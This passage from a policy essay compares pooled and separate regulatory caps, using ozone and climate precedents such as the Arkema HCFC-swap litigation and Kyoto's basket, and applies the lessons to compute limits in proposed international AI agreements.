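| Percentage allowed in 2014 | 0.47 | 26.1 |
| Allowance in 2014 | 470 kg | 30,845 kg |
| Weighted by ODP | 31 kg | 1,697 kg |

Weighted by ozone damage, the swap is even in 2008, but by 2014 it leaves the company with about 55 times as much as it would have had without swapping. The real advantage would have been somewhat smaller, because EPA would have lowered the HCFC-22 percentage for everyone to make room for the new baselines.

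EPA first proposed baselines that included the swaps, but in December 2009 it left the swaps out. It said that counting them would give the two companies 38 and 912 per cent more HCFC-22 allowances and every other company 16 per cent fewer. It also worried that companies would rearrange their holdings before each new cut, so that the phase-out would no longer remove the worst chemicals first.

The problem came from combining the treaty's exchange rate, the ODP ratio, with a separate timetable for each chemical. The ratio does not account for one allowance shrinking to almost nothing while the other keeps a quarter of its value. If every HCFC had faced the same percentage cut, as the treaty's single limit would have permitted, a permanent swap would have been as even in 2014 as it was in 2008. An agreement on AI compute could have the same problem if it cut training budgets faster than inference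 budgets and let companies permanently convert one into the other.

Arkema and Solvay sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for them by two votes to one in August 2010. The majority relied mostly on EPA's paperwork. The agency had approved the swaps as baseline transfers, and in August 2008 it had sent Arkema a table of the company's "current" baselines, updated for "permanent trades". The court held that EPA could ban such swaps in future but could not undo completed ones without permission from Congress.

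Judge Randolph disagreed. He pointed out that EPA's 2003 rules had described a permanent transfer as one between companies, and that Solvay's own request explained "permanent" as covering 2008 and 2009. He also saw that a company like Arkema could get around the phase-out by converting its new HCFC-22 allowances back to HCFC-142b every year. It could then keep making a chemical whose allowances EPA was cutting by more than 99 per cent. In the example above, converting allowances to HCFC-22 and back would yield 26,100 kg of HCFC-142b in 2014 instead of 470 kg.

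The majority may well have been right that EPA had approved these swaps, but Randolph's objection is hard to answer on policy grounds. Even the majority accepted that EPA's reasons might justify banning such swaps in the future.

The ruling caused a good deal of disruption because EPA read it as cancelling every company's allowances for both chemicals, which left nobody with a legal right to make or import them. The agency issued interim allowances for 2011. In January 2012 and January 2013, it told companies that for a limited period it would not enforce the ban if they stayed within specified amounts. EPA issued the final rule in April 2013, five years after Arkema's request. The rule built the swaps into the new baselines and gave companies extra allowances to make up for what they had missed in 2010.

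Meanwhile, the competitors, Honeywell and DuPont, had sued, arguing that the law allows swaps between chemicals only "for the same year", so the 2008 swaps could not affect later baselines. EPA told the court that it also thought the Arkema ruling was wrong. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the companies in *Honeywell International, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) because a three-judge panel must follow the court's earlier rulings. Judge Brown, who had written the Arkema opinion, dissented only because she thought the companies had sued too late.

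The D.C. Circuit called the allowances a "zero-sum system", in which Arkema's and Solvay's gain was Honeywell's loss. That is nearly right, but the recalculated baselines also led EPA to issue more production allowances for both chemicals than it had planned in 2009, although it kept the national total within the treaty's limit. The lawsuits were mainly about market share, and their outcome made little difference to the ozone layer.

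Companies can no longer make such swaps. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfers of allowances of class II controlled substances*, as it stood in August 2026, forbids permanent swaps between chemicals. It does let a company convert allowances from one HCFC to another for a particular year, during that year or in the 30 days after it. A company may also permanently transfer its baseline for one HCFC to another company, because the buyer then faces the same cuts the seller would have faced.

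### HFC allowances without a chemical's name

For HFCs, the United States dropped the separate accounts. Under a 2020 law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, each allowance covers the warming equivalent of one tonne of carbon dioxide, and companies can use it for any HFC. Making ten tonnes of HFC-134a takes 14,300 allowances, which a company could instead use to make about 21 tonnes of HFC-32, without converting them or asking EPA.

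The offset now applies to sales between companies. J. J. Keller's *Transfers of allowances* (2024), a compliance publisher's copy of the federal rule, puts it at 5 per cent. J. J. Keller's *How do HFC allowance transfers work* explains that EPA takes 105 allowances from the seller for every 100 the buyer receives. A company that changes which HFC it makes loses no allowances, whereas a CFC producer would have lost 1 per cent for the same kind of change.

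A few HFC allowances are less flexible. Some are reserved for specific applications, and their holders may transfer them only for use in the same type of application, with a 1 per cent offset. New companies that receive allowances from a special reserve cannot transfer them at all. These rules limit who may use an allowance and for what purpose, but not which HFC they may choose.

This design lets companies concentrate on the most profitable HFC, even if it warms the climate a great deal. HFCs that cause more warming require more allowances per tonne, so a tonne of HFC-125 uses more than five times as many as a tonne of HFC-32. EPA can run the cap without forecasting demand for each gas, but the cap alone cannot guarantee that the HFC that causes the most warming goes first. If regulators want a particular HFC gone sooner, they need a separate rule for it.

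The question in Arkema can't arise in the same form, because the baseline isn't tied to a particular chemical and so doesn't change when a company switches chemicals. Companies can still dispute the size of each baseline. If a government bases allowances on past use weighted by warming, a company that sold a tonne of HFC-125 gets about two and a half times as many as one that sold a tonne of HFC-134a. The company that sold HFC-125 can then use its surplus to expand in gases that cause less warming. A compute budget based on past FLOP would similarly favour the companies that had used the most before baselines were set.

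The EU's 2024 regulation on fluorinated gases also counts HFCs by warming effect. It sets quotas in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so companies can change their mix of HFCs without converting anything. The EU charges companies €3 per tonne of quota, which takes back some of the windfall they would get if the quota were free.

In the 1990s the EU's flexibility came mostly from how people used CFCs. The treaty measured cuts from 1986, when the United States had already given up most aerosol uses and the EU had not, so EU companies could make part of their cuts cheaply in spray cans. Hammitt suggests this may explain why CFCs appear to have been cheaper in the EU than in the United States.

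## When does one pooled cap protect as well as several separate ones?

A pooled cap protects as well as separate caps with the same total when no swap under it changes the harm. Accurate weights are not enough to ensure this, because each weight is one fixed number, while the harm from a chemical may depend on what else is in the air and on when and where people release it.

### When a swap is harmless

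To start with, the total harm must equal the sum of the harms from each thing in the pool. This isn't quite true of halons and CFCs, because chlorine from CFCs makes halons more destructive. It might not be true of compute either, if running a model does more harm the more compute went into training it.

The weights must also be proportional to the harm. If every weight were half what it should be, swaps would still be even, and a government could correct the error by halving the cap. Swaps become uneven when the weights are off by different factors.

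Timing can matter even if the weights are right in the long run. Two gases may do the same damage over a century, but one may do most of it in the first ten years. Swapping one for the other is harmless only if it doesn't matter when the damage happens.

The last condition is that location makes no difference. Greenhouse gases meet this condition because they mix quickly and spread evenly through the atmosphere (Scott Barrett, *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, 2009). Soot doesn't, because if a power station in a desert emits a tonne less and one in a city emits a tonne more, the national total stays the same but more people breathe the soot.

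### How much harm wrong weights can allow

Let $x_i$ be the weighted quantity of item $i$, and $r_i$ the true harm from each weighted unit of it. If harms add up, the total harm is

$$H = \sum_i r_i\,x_i$$

With correct weights, every $r_i$ is the same and only the total quantity matters. With wrong weights, the mix matters too. A fully used pooled cap $C$ fixes the total but lets users fill it entirely with the least harmful item or entirely with the most harmful one, so

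$$C\,r_{\min} \le H \le C\,r_{\max}$$

Now suppose a government divides $C$ into separate caps $C_b$, one for each basket $b$. The same reasoning applies inside each basket:

$$\sum_b C_b\,r_{\min,b} \;\le\; H \;\le\; \sum_b C_b\,r_{\max,b}$$

Every $r$ in a basket lies between the overall lowest and highest, so the range under separate caps always lies within the range under the pool. If each basket holds a single item, the range under separate caps shrinks to one value.

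For example, if two items have $r$ of 1 and 3, a pooled cap of 100 permits harm from 100 to 300. Separate caps of 80 and 20 fix it at 80 × 1 + 20 × 3 = 140.

Separate caps make the harm more predictable, but not necessarily low. If the government had set them the other way round, at 20 and 80, the harm would be 260. A pooled cap can also give a firm guarantee if it is tight enough. A cap of 46 keeps the harm below 140 even if users choose only the worse item, but it allows them less than half as much in total.

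The harm within the pool's range depends on what users want. They fill the cap with whatever is most valuable to them per weighted unit, so the harm approaches 300 only if the item with an $r$ of 3 is the most valuable by that measure. Too low a weight makes this more likely, because each kilogram of the item then uses too little of the cap.

Pooling also lets users of one item take up allowance that another item leaves unused. Suppose demand for the safer item falls to 60, leaving 20 units of its separate cap of 80 unused. With separate caps, the harm drops to 60 + 20 × 3 = 120. With a pool, users of the other item can take the spare 20 units, and the harm rises to 60 + 40 × 3 = 180.

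Something similar happened between countries under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The treaty allowed Russia and Ukraine to emit as much as in their base year. Figures in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) show that by 2005 emissions were about 29 per cent below that level in Russia and about 55 per cent below it in Ukraine. Countries that were over their limits could buy this unused allowance, known as "hot air", and comply without anyone cutting emissions.

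### What pooling saves

The case for pooling is mostly about cost. Any mix of items that satisfies a set of separate caps also satisfies a pooled cap with the same total. So the cheapest way to meet the pooled cap never costs more than the cheapest way to meet the separate caps, and it often costs less.

Suppose a country emits 80 weighted units of item A, with an $r$ of 1, and 20 of item B, with an $r$ of 3. Cutting a unit of A costs €10 and cutting a unit of B costs €40.

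| Rule | A | B | Cost | Harm | Most harm permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 80 | 20 | – | 140 | no limit |
| Separate caps of 70 and 10 | 70 | 10 | €500 | 100 | 100 |
| Pooled cap of 80 | 60 | 20 | €200 | 120 | 240 |
| Pooled cap of 50 | 30 | 20 | €500 | 90 | 150 |

With the same weighted total of 80, the pool saves €300 but leaves more harm, because users make all their cuts in A. But if the government uses the saving to tighten the pooled cap to 50, the pool leaves less harm than the separate caps at the same cost, even though the weights are wrong by a factor of three.

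This is a good argument for pooling, but it depends on the government tightening the cap and on costs staying as they are. If B became more valuable than A, users could fill the pool with B, and the harm would rise to 150.

A pool also spares the regulator from forecasting demand for each item, which the EPA got wrong for HCFC-22.

### Would one ozone basket have worked?

*Limitations of single-basket trading* (Daniel, Solomon and colleagues, 2012) compared the Montreal Protocol's separate groups with a hypothetical single basket for all ozone-depleting chemicals. It found that a single basket could have put the treaty's early success at risk, because many different combinations of cuts would have met the same weighted total, but their effects on the ozone layer would have differed.

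The lifetimes of the chemicals show how this could happen. Methyl chloroform lasts about five years in the atmosphere and CFC-12 about a century. The treaty's weights are steady-state figures, so they count all the damage a gas eventually does, whenever it does it. If a gas has an average lifetime of $\tau$ years, the share of its damage that occurs within $t$ years of release is roughly

$$1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

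Ten years after release, methyl chloroform has done about 86 per cent of its damage and CFC-12 about 10 per cent, ignoring the few years each gas takes to reach the ozone layer.

The world's 1985 output of methyl chloroform was about 55 weighted kt. Avoiding one year's release of that amount prevents about 48 weighted kt of damage over the following decade. Avoiding 55 kt of CFC-12 prevents only about 5, although the two cuts are equal in the long run. In a single basket, producers could have kept making methyl chloroform and cut CFC-12 instead, and the ozone layer would have recovered more slowly at first. Because methyl chloroform had its own group, producers had to phase it out by 1996 whatever they did about CFC-12.

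A pooled cap could therefore have had a lower weighted total than the separate groups and still have done worse in the early years. Daniel and colleagues show only that a single basket permitted slower progress. The size of any slowdown would have depended on which chemicals were cheapest to replace.

They also found that, in climate policy, a single basket leaves less doubt about the outcome when emissions fall quickly than when they fall slowly. The earlier example gives one reason. If a pooled cap falls steadily from 100 to zero over five years, it permits 250 weighted units in all. With an $r$ of 1 for one item and 3 for the other, the total harm is between 250 and 750. If the cap takes twenty years to reach zero, it permits 1,000 units and harm of 1,000 to 3,000, a range four times as wide. A cap that never reaches zero, such as the one on HFCs, leaves some doubt for as long as it lasts.

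Daniel and colleagues left technological and economic constraints out of their climate analysis, so it covers some mixes of gases that nobody would choose in practice. They therefore suggest weighing the flexibility of a single basket against the extra uncertainty for each set of policies, and do not claim that separate baskets are always better.

### Methane and carbon dioxide in one basket

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average between 2008 and 2012. Each country had a single cap covering carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of industrial gas, including HFCs. Barrett writes that economists celebrated this design because it let countries cut whichever gases were cheapest to cut.

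Kyoto's weights, and those most governments still use, compare the warming from each gas over 100 years. On recent figures, a tonne of methane counts as 27.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But methane fades after a few decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. If a country cuts carbon dioxide instead of the equivalent amount of methane, the world will be warmer for the next few decades but cooler later.

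Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the single-basket mindset*, tested how much this matters using two sets of emission pathways, one from the database for the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and one they generated themselves. They sorted the pathways by whether warming in 2050 stayed below a threshold, then checked how well statistical models could predict this from emissions alone. The single-basket model used only cumulative emissions, with methane converted to its carbon dioxide equivalent. The two-basket model used cumulative carbon dioxide and a separate figure for methane, such as the total from the previous 44 years.

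The two-basket model did better on both sets. With an illustrative goal of 1.7 °C, the largest overshoot among the cases it wrongly classed as safe was one-seventh of the other model's. The advantage was smaller for the IPCC pathways, in which carbon dioxide and methane mostly fall together. When they do, their total is nearly as informative as separate figures.

This is good evidence that a single total may not show how warm the world will be in 2050. It is weaker evidence about treaties, because the study sorted existing pathways and did not model how governments would respond to one cap or two.

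*Aligning long-term climate mitigation with enhanced methane action* examines the opposite swap.

The 2024 paper looks at countries that promise deeper methane cuts under the 2021 Global Methane Pledge. Their national climate targets usually add all greenhouse gases together, so a country that counts its extra methane cuts toward an existing target can emit more carbon dioxide and still meet that target. Cutting an extra million tonnes of methane makes room for 27.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The paper finds that such swaps could significantly set back long-term efforts to limit warming.

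New Zealand, where livestock produce a large share of emissions, ruled out this exchange in its domestic targets. A 2019 law required net zero emissions by 2050 for every greenhouse gas except biogenic methane, which comes mainly from livestock and waste. It separately required biogenic methane to fall 10 per cent below 2017 levels by 2030 and 24 to 47 per cent below them by 2050. In October 2025 the government announced that it would lower the 2050 range to 14 to 24 per cent.

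The change shows a weakness of separate caps. When a government relaxes the target for one industry, nobody else has to make up the difference. Under a pooled cap with a fixed total, easier terms for farmers would mean larger cuts for someone else, who would have a reason to object.

### Better weights or more baskets?

Governments could keep a single basket and correct its weights, but no fixed weight for methane can be right for both 2050 and 2150. Measuring warming over 20 years instead of 100 raises methane's weight to about 80, which gives countries more reason to cut methane soon. But each tonne of methane they cut then allows nearly three times as much carbon dioxide as under the 100-year weight, which makes the long-term problem worse.

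Other measures take more account of timing. GWP*, for example, responds to changes in the rate of methane emissions. Miller and colleagues tested it along with the 20-year and 100-year weights, and the two-basket model did better than all of them.

Another reply is that imperfect weights don't cost much. *Cost-effective implementation of the Paris Agreement using flexible greenhouse gas metrics* (2020) modelled a path on which warming passes 1.5 °C and returns to that level around 2150. Using the 100-year weights throughout cost 4.0 per cent more than the cheapest path, or $57.6 trillion instead of $55.3 trillion. The extra spending also kept peak warming slightly lower, at 2.64 °C instead of 2.76 °C.

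Governments might reasonably accept a 4 per cent higher cost for a simple rule. But that figure is for a single scenario in which total emissions are set to bring warming back to 1.5 °C. A real treaty sets the weighted total in advance and leaves the mix to its members, so wrong weights may lead to a different temperature as well as a higher cost.

Weber, Knutti and Brunner (2026) make a related objection in *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C*. When a target combines the gases, how much methane a country should cut depends on modelling choices and on what the modellers treat as equivalent. With a separate methane target, governments still have to make a judgement, but everyone can see what they chose.

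### Paying factories to destroy HFC-23

HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and each tonne warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism let industrialised countries meet part of their caps by paying for cuts in developing countries, which had no caps. A factory that destroyed a tonne of HFC-23 could therefore sell more than 10,000 credits, worth over €100,000 at €10 each.

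Destroying the gas cost far less than that. Barrett cites a 2007 estimate by the legal scholar Michael Wara that countries could eliminate these emissions for less than €100 million, saving €4.6 billion in credits. Wara also calculated that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. This gave them a reason to make more HCFC-22, so they could be paid to destroy more HFC-23.

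The single basket, which critics often blame for this, was only part of the problem. It made a credit for HFC-23 worth as much as any other credit, however little it cost to destroy the gas. But factories had an incentive to create more waste gas because they were paid to destroy it and had no cap of their own. If their emissions had counted toward a pooled cap, every extra tonne of HFC-23 would have used up allowances, and they would have gained nothing by making more in order to destroy it.

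The Montreal Protocol pays for cuts more cheaply through its Multilateral Fund, which rich countries finance. The Fund covers developing countries' costs of compliance instead of buying credits at a market price. EIA's *Carbon Trading Imperils the Climate Protection Legacy and Ambitions* (2024), a campaign group's briefing against carbon trading, reports the Fund's estimate that it spent about $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent up to 2021. That figure covers the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals in general, so it isn't directly comparable with HFC-23, but it suggests that a buyer can save a great deal by paying what a cut costs instead of what it would be worth in a pool.

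### Barrett's case for separate agreements

Barrett objects to Kyoto's basket for a different reason. He accepts that pooling lowers the cost of cutting emissions, but argues that it makes a treaty harder to enforce. If one agreement covers every gas and industry, its enforcement may be only as strong as its weakest part. He would split the problem into linked agreements, each with the penalties that suit it best.

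Barrett's main example is aluminium. When he wrote, twelve countries made 82 per cent of the world's supply, and the industry used only two smelting technologies. Governments could agree on a standard for smelters, help poorer countries to meet it and restrict aluminium imports from countries that refused to join. A threat to block aluminium is easier to believe than a threat to block all trade with a country that misses its national target. Electricity rarely crosses borders, so trade restrictions would have little effect in that sector, and Barrett would leave enforcement there to national governments.

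He also thinks that a separate agreement modelled on Montreal would have controlled HFCs and the other industrial gases better than Kyoto did. In his 2009 report, he notes that industrialised countries' emissions of these gases rose by 10 per cent between 1990 and 2006, more than those of any other greenhouse gas. This is weak evidence against the basket, because Kyoto's limits did not begin until 2008 and industry was switching from CFCs to HFCs in those years. Stronger support for his proposal came in 2016, when governments agreed on separate HFC limits under the Montreal Protocol itself.

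Kyoto's failures are a poor test of pooling. By Barrett's own account, the United States stayed out and developing countries had no limits. A country that exceeded its cap by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a generous new cap first or refuse to take part. Separate caps for each gas would have had the same problems if the same countries had enforced them in the same way.

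The Montreal Protocol had several advantages besides its separate groups. Barrett lists permanent limits, payments to developing countries and a ban on trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Substitutes were also fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the substitutes. Barrett's enforcement argument is plausible, but it supports separate agreements more than separate caps. Montreal has many caps in one treaty and used the threat of trade restrictions to enforce them.

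Barrett concedes that his approach is by design less cost-effective than a Kyoto-style treaty would have been if it had worked. An economist who prefers a single basket can reply that better enforcement would make the cheaper treaty work too. That is realistic only if governments would punish a country for missing a broad national target, and under Kyoto they had not agreed on a binding penalty.

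## What do proposed AI agreements pool and what do they cap separately?

Most proposed AI agreements limit the size of each training run, and some also limit how fast a finished system may run. Few limit a total, as Montreal's groups and Kyoto's basket do. Training and inference rarely share a cap, so a developer who does less of one usually gains no extra allowance for the other. The few pooled designs cover all the compute behind a single AI output, a set of large training runs, or a supply of chips.

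### Four sets of limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical limits in only four, because the others focus on how to verify an agreement. The tightest limits are in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets a much higher limit on training and relies on liability and licensing to manage systems below its limits. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) sets a similar training limit, but Aguirre describes its plan as more centralised, with one international body in charge of all frontier development. The fourth proposal with numerical limits is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

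| Proposal | Largest training run | Largest post-training run | Highest speed | Oversight starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | counts toward training | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | none | 10^22 FLOP, or a cluster above 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | no number | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |

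The last two rows follow Koopmanschap and Barten. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second (FLOP/s), so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. *A Narrow Path* gives no number for post-training because it requires a licence for any change that makes a model more capable. In its brief on a US regulator, the campaign group ControlAI also starts training licences at 10^25 FLOP.

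Aguirre's training limit of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times MIRI's limit of 10^24. When he wrote in March 2025, nobody had used that much to train a system. Several well-known models had already exceeded MIRI's limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. In a post explaining its thresholds, MIRI says that nobody knows how much training a dangerous system would take, so governments should start low.

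Neither limit would hold capability steady for long. MIRI cites an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. On that trend, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. To offset this, governments would have to cut the 10^24 limit to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP by then.

Both proposals let officials lower the limits. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately for thirty days if waiting would be a security risk. After that, the change lapses unless the United States and China, the first members of the governing council, both approve it. Either country could therefore block a change, whereas no single Party to the Montreal Protocol can block a revision to a weight when the others vote for it.

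### Training and post-training

In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre pools the two kinds of training by adding the compute for fine-tuning a model to the compute used to train the original. Under the 10^27 FLOP cap, a developer with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP could use another 9 × 10^26 FLOP to improve it. Under the MIRI draft, a model of that size that already existed when the treaty began could receive only 10^23 FLOP of further training in any one run.

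For existing models, MIRI's separate limit on post-training is more lenient than a pooled limit of 10^24 FLOP would be, although it looks stricter. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. If post-training counted toward the same limit, these models would have been over it before the treaty began, and nobody could fine-tune them at all. A separate limit allows small changes but prohibits large ones. MIRI doesn't try to stop people from using the models, since many developers have published theirs for anyone to download.

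The draft applies its limits to each run separately. As worded, it would let a developer train the same existing model ten times in succession, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time. Each run would be legal, but together they would use nine times the post-training limit. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could stop the series. Smaller runs need no approval. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so one small cluster could complete about fifty such runs in a year, for a total of 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

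### What does a limit on speed cover?

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to inference. The *Appendixes* define the inference rate as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For a single model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the chips that run it, so the limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. It applies to each system, which may consist of several connected models. A data centre could run five unconnected systems at 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s each without exceeding the limit, but the same five would exceed it if they worked together on one stream of outputs.

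The 16-H100 threshold in the MIRI draft applies to a cluster's capacity, whatever its owner uses it for. Larger clusters must move into declared facilities where inspectors can monitor them. There they may run existing models with no limit on the total, provided inspectors can confirm they aren't training new ones. The technical body may slow the chips down, but only to help inspectors tell permitted work from prohibited work.

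*A Narrow Path* is harder to classify because Koopmanschap and Barten list its 10^19 FLOP/s limit as a processing speed, which could describe either a running system or a cluster. If it limits clusters, it would slow training greatly, since a cluster would need about three years to reach the 10^27 FLOP training limit. If it limits inference, it would restrict finished systems to a tenth of the speed Aguirre allows and would not limit training clusters.

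A limit in FLOP/s and a limit in FLOP are easy to compare once the time is known. If a system runs at speed $S$, the time it takes to perform $F$ operations is

$$t = \frac{F}{S} = \frac{10^{27}}{10^{20}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

A system running at Aguirre's maximum speed would therefore perform as many operations in 116 days as his largest permitted training run uses, and about 3.2 times as many in a year. His reporting thresholds have the same ratio, since 10^25 operations divided by 10^18 operations per second is also 10^7 seconds.

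This makes the speed limit a kind of rigid yearly limit for one system. An annual budget would let a company that left a system idle for six months run it at double speed for the next six, but the speed limit does not.

### Why MIRI leaves inference uncapped

MIRI's reason for limiting only training is mostly practical. In its draft, MIRI says it is much easier for inspectors to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. MIRI also judges that models available in August 2025 were not obviously capable of advancing that research very far.

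That judgement becomes less reliable the longer governments wait. The treaty would let people keep using any model that existed when it took effect, so each year of delay adds more capable models to those permitted. MIRI accepts that if anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments will have to control both training and inference. The draft contains no inference cap for that situation, and says that controls on inference would be more invasive.

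### A pool inside a single output

Aguirre's main provisions go further than separate limits on training and speed. They apply the 10^27 FLOP limit to all the compute that goes into any one output, so training and inference share a cap. The *Appendixes* count the training of every model involved, the preparation of data and the operations that produce the output itself toward this limit.

For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP could use up to 10^26 FLOP on one answer, which would take about 12 days at the maximum speed. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP could work on one answer for about 58 days at that speed.

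This exchange allows far more than Montreal's, where giving up one tonne makes room for another only once. A developer who uses 10^26 fewer FLOP to train a model can use 10^26 more on every answer the model gives. The rule suits a concern about how much computation goes into a single decision or plan, but it does little to limit total computation.

It may also limit how long a system can work alone. When a system builds on its own earlier outputs, the compute used to produce them keeps counting toward the limit until a person significantly changes the input. An autonomous system running at full speed could therefore reach the limit within weeks, unless people kept making such changes.

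The worked example in the *Appendixes*, however, applies 10^27 FLOP only to training and sets a separate limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on inference. An agreement would have to choose between the two versions. A model trained with exactly 10^27 FLOP could run indefinitely under separate limits, but it could not run at all under the pooled limit, because even one more operation would exceed the cap.

### Any number of runs

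The four training limits apply to each run, not to a year's total, so a developer may carry out any number of runs below them. Its yearly total depends on how many chips it has and how long it runs them. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Training even 103 such models would take more than 10^27 FLOP in total. Aguirre's ceiling would allow each of them that stayed below 10^27 FLOP.

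Arms control has used both kinds of limit, and the MIRI draft cites examples of each. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited every American and Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons, but not the number of tests. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads in total, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers.

A per-run ceiling makes sense if the main danger is one system that is too capable. Ten models trained with 10^24 FLOP each are unlikely to do what one model trained with 10^25 can do, so the harm from separate runs doesn't add up in the sense used earlier for gases. An annual budget could even increase the danger, since a developer could put the compute for ten small runs into one large one.

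Other harms do grow with total compute. If companies use AI to replace workers or carry out cyberattacks, a thousand moderately capable systems may do more damage than one very capable system. A cap on each run would do little to prevent this. Aguirre expects that his compute limits would probably fail to stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limits were quite low, so he also proposes liability and licensing.

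Ceilings also require less inspection than budgets do. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so one overlooked cluster of that size poses little threat to the ceiling. But even if each trained its own small model, a thousand such clusters would together perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year, five times an annual budget of 10^26 FLOP.

A low ceiling is still hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images and other methods can mostly find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody is hiding them, but smaller ones are much harder to find. At the speed MIRI assumes, a hidden centre with 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, 10^25 in about 12 days and 10^27 in more than three years. Aguirre's higher ceiling therefore gives inspectors more time to catch a violator, although MIRI's lower one gives more protection if everyone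 obeys it.

### Permits for large training runs

A yearly total can serve as a threshold for regulation instead of a cap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) discusses regulating a company once its annual spending on AI research or compute passes a certain amount. This would count many runs together, but a company above the threshold could keep spending as long as it followed the extra rules.

Joel Christoph's proposal is closer to the Montreal Protocol. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, proposes a cap on the total compute for high-stakes training runs in each period. A regulator would decide which runs count as high-stakes and auction permits for them, measured in units of compute. Developers could trade the permits, and random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating.

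Each developer's permits would also depend on a risk multiplier. If run $j$ uses $x_j$ FLOP and its developer has a multiplier of $m_j$, the cap $C$ requires

$$\sum_j m_j\,x_j \le C$$

This looks like Montreal's calculated level, with the multiplier in place of the ODP. Suppose one developer has a multiplier of 1.6 and another, with better safeguards, has one of 0.8. If the first gives up a run of 10^26 FLOP, it can sell permits for 1.6 × 10^26 units. The second can use them for 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training, twice as much as the first gave up.

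Whether that swap is harmless depends on the multipliers, which are far less certain than ODPs. Chemists can give CFC-113 one weight that applies to every factory, but Christoph's regulator would have to use independent evaluations to judge each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. Developers would have a financial reason to do well in these evaluations, and might do so without being much safer in practice. The evaluators would also have to set the multiplier before training, when the new model's abilities are still unknown.

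Trading could also concentrate compute in a single large run. If ten developers each hold permits for a run of 10^26 FLOP, one could buy the other nine developers' permits and train a model with 10^27. Christoph counts moving compute to its most valuable uses as an advantage of trading, but the most valuable run may also be the most dangerous. His article sets no maximum size for a run, though an agreement could fairly easily combine tradable permits with a per-run ceiling.

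The permits would cover only high-stakes training, not inference or training runs that the regulator considered too small. Christoph recognises that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold and that compute isn't the same as harm. He presents permits as one part of a wider system that includes evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses.

He also draws a warning from the EU carbon market, although emissions there have fallen by about 47 per cent since 2005. The EU issued too many permits at first, and their price collapsed and didn't recover until regulators tightened the cap. A compute regulator who overestimated demand would have the same problem, because the cap would be too high to change anyone's plans.

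### Limiting chips instead of computation

The MIRI draft also lets its governing council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. The cap is meant to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth, without letting any country build up enough spare capacity to leave the treaty and develop superintelligence quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Koopmanschap and Barten) also lists production caps among its measures.

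This limit on new chips is the closest the MIRI draft comes to an annual budget, but it doesn't limit the work the chips do. If factories could make 1 million H100s a year and each lasted five years, the world would eventually have 5 million in use. Running at full speed, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^29 operations a year. Their owners could divide that between training and inference however they liked, subject to the treaty's other rules.

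In January 2025 the US government adopted a pooled limit of this kind for exports. Its AI Diffusion Framework, since rescinded, gave countries allocations of chip performance that covered every use, from training models to answering customers' questions. As Kumar and Manning note, the framework also applied a separate training threshold of 10^26 FLOP to each model to identify those that had to meet further requirements.

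US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A limit in TPP works like Montreal's limits in ODP-tonnes, since a buyer can replace one H100 with two chips of half its performance.

A country with an allocation equal to 50,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in a year at full speed. It could use all of them to train one enormous model, or use none for training. Pooling training and inference in this way is simple to administer because the exporting country counts chips at the border and doesn't need to know how they are used. It protects poorly if training is much more dangerous than inference, because the buyer decides how much of each to do.

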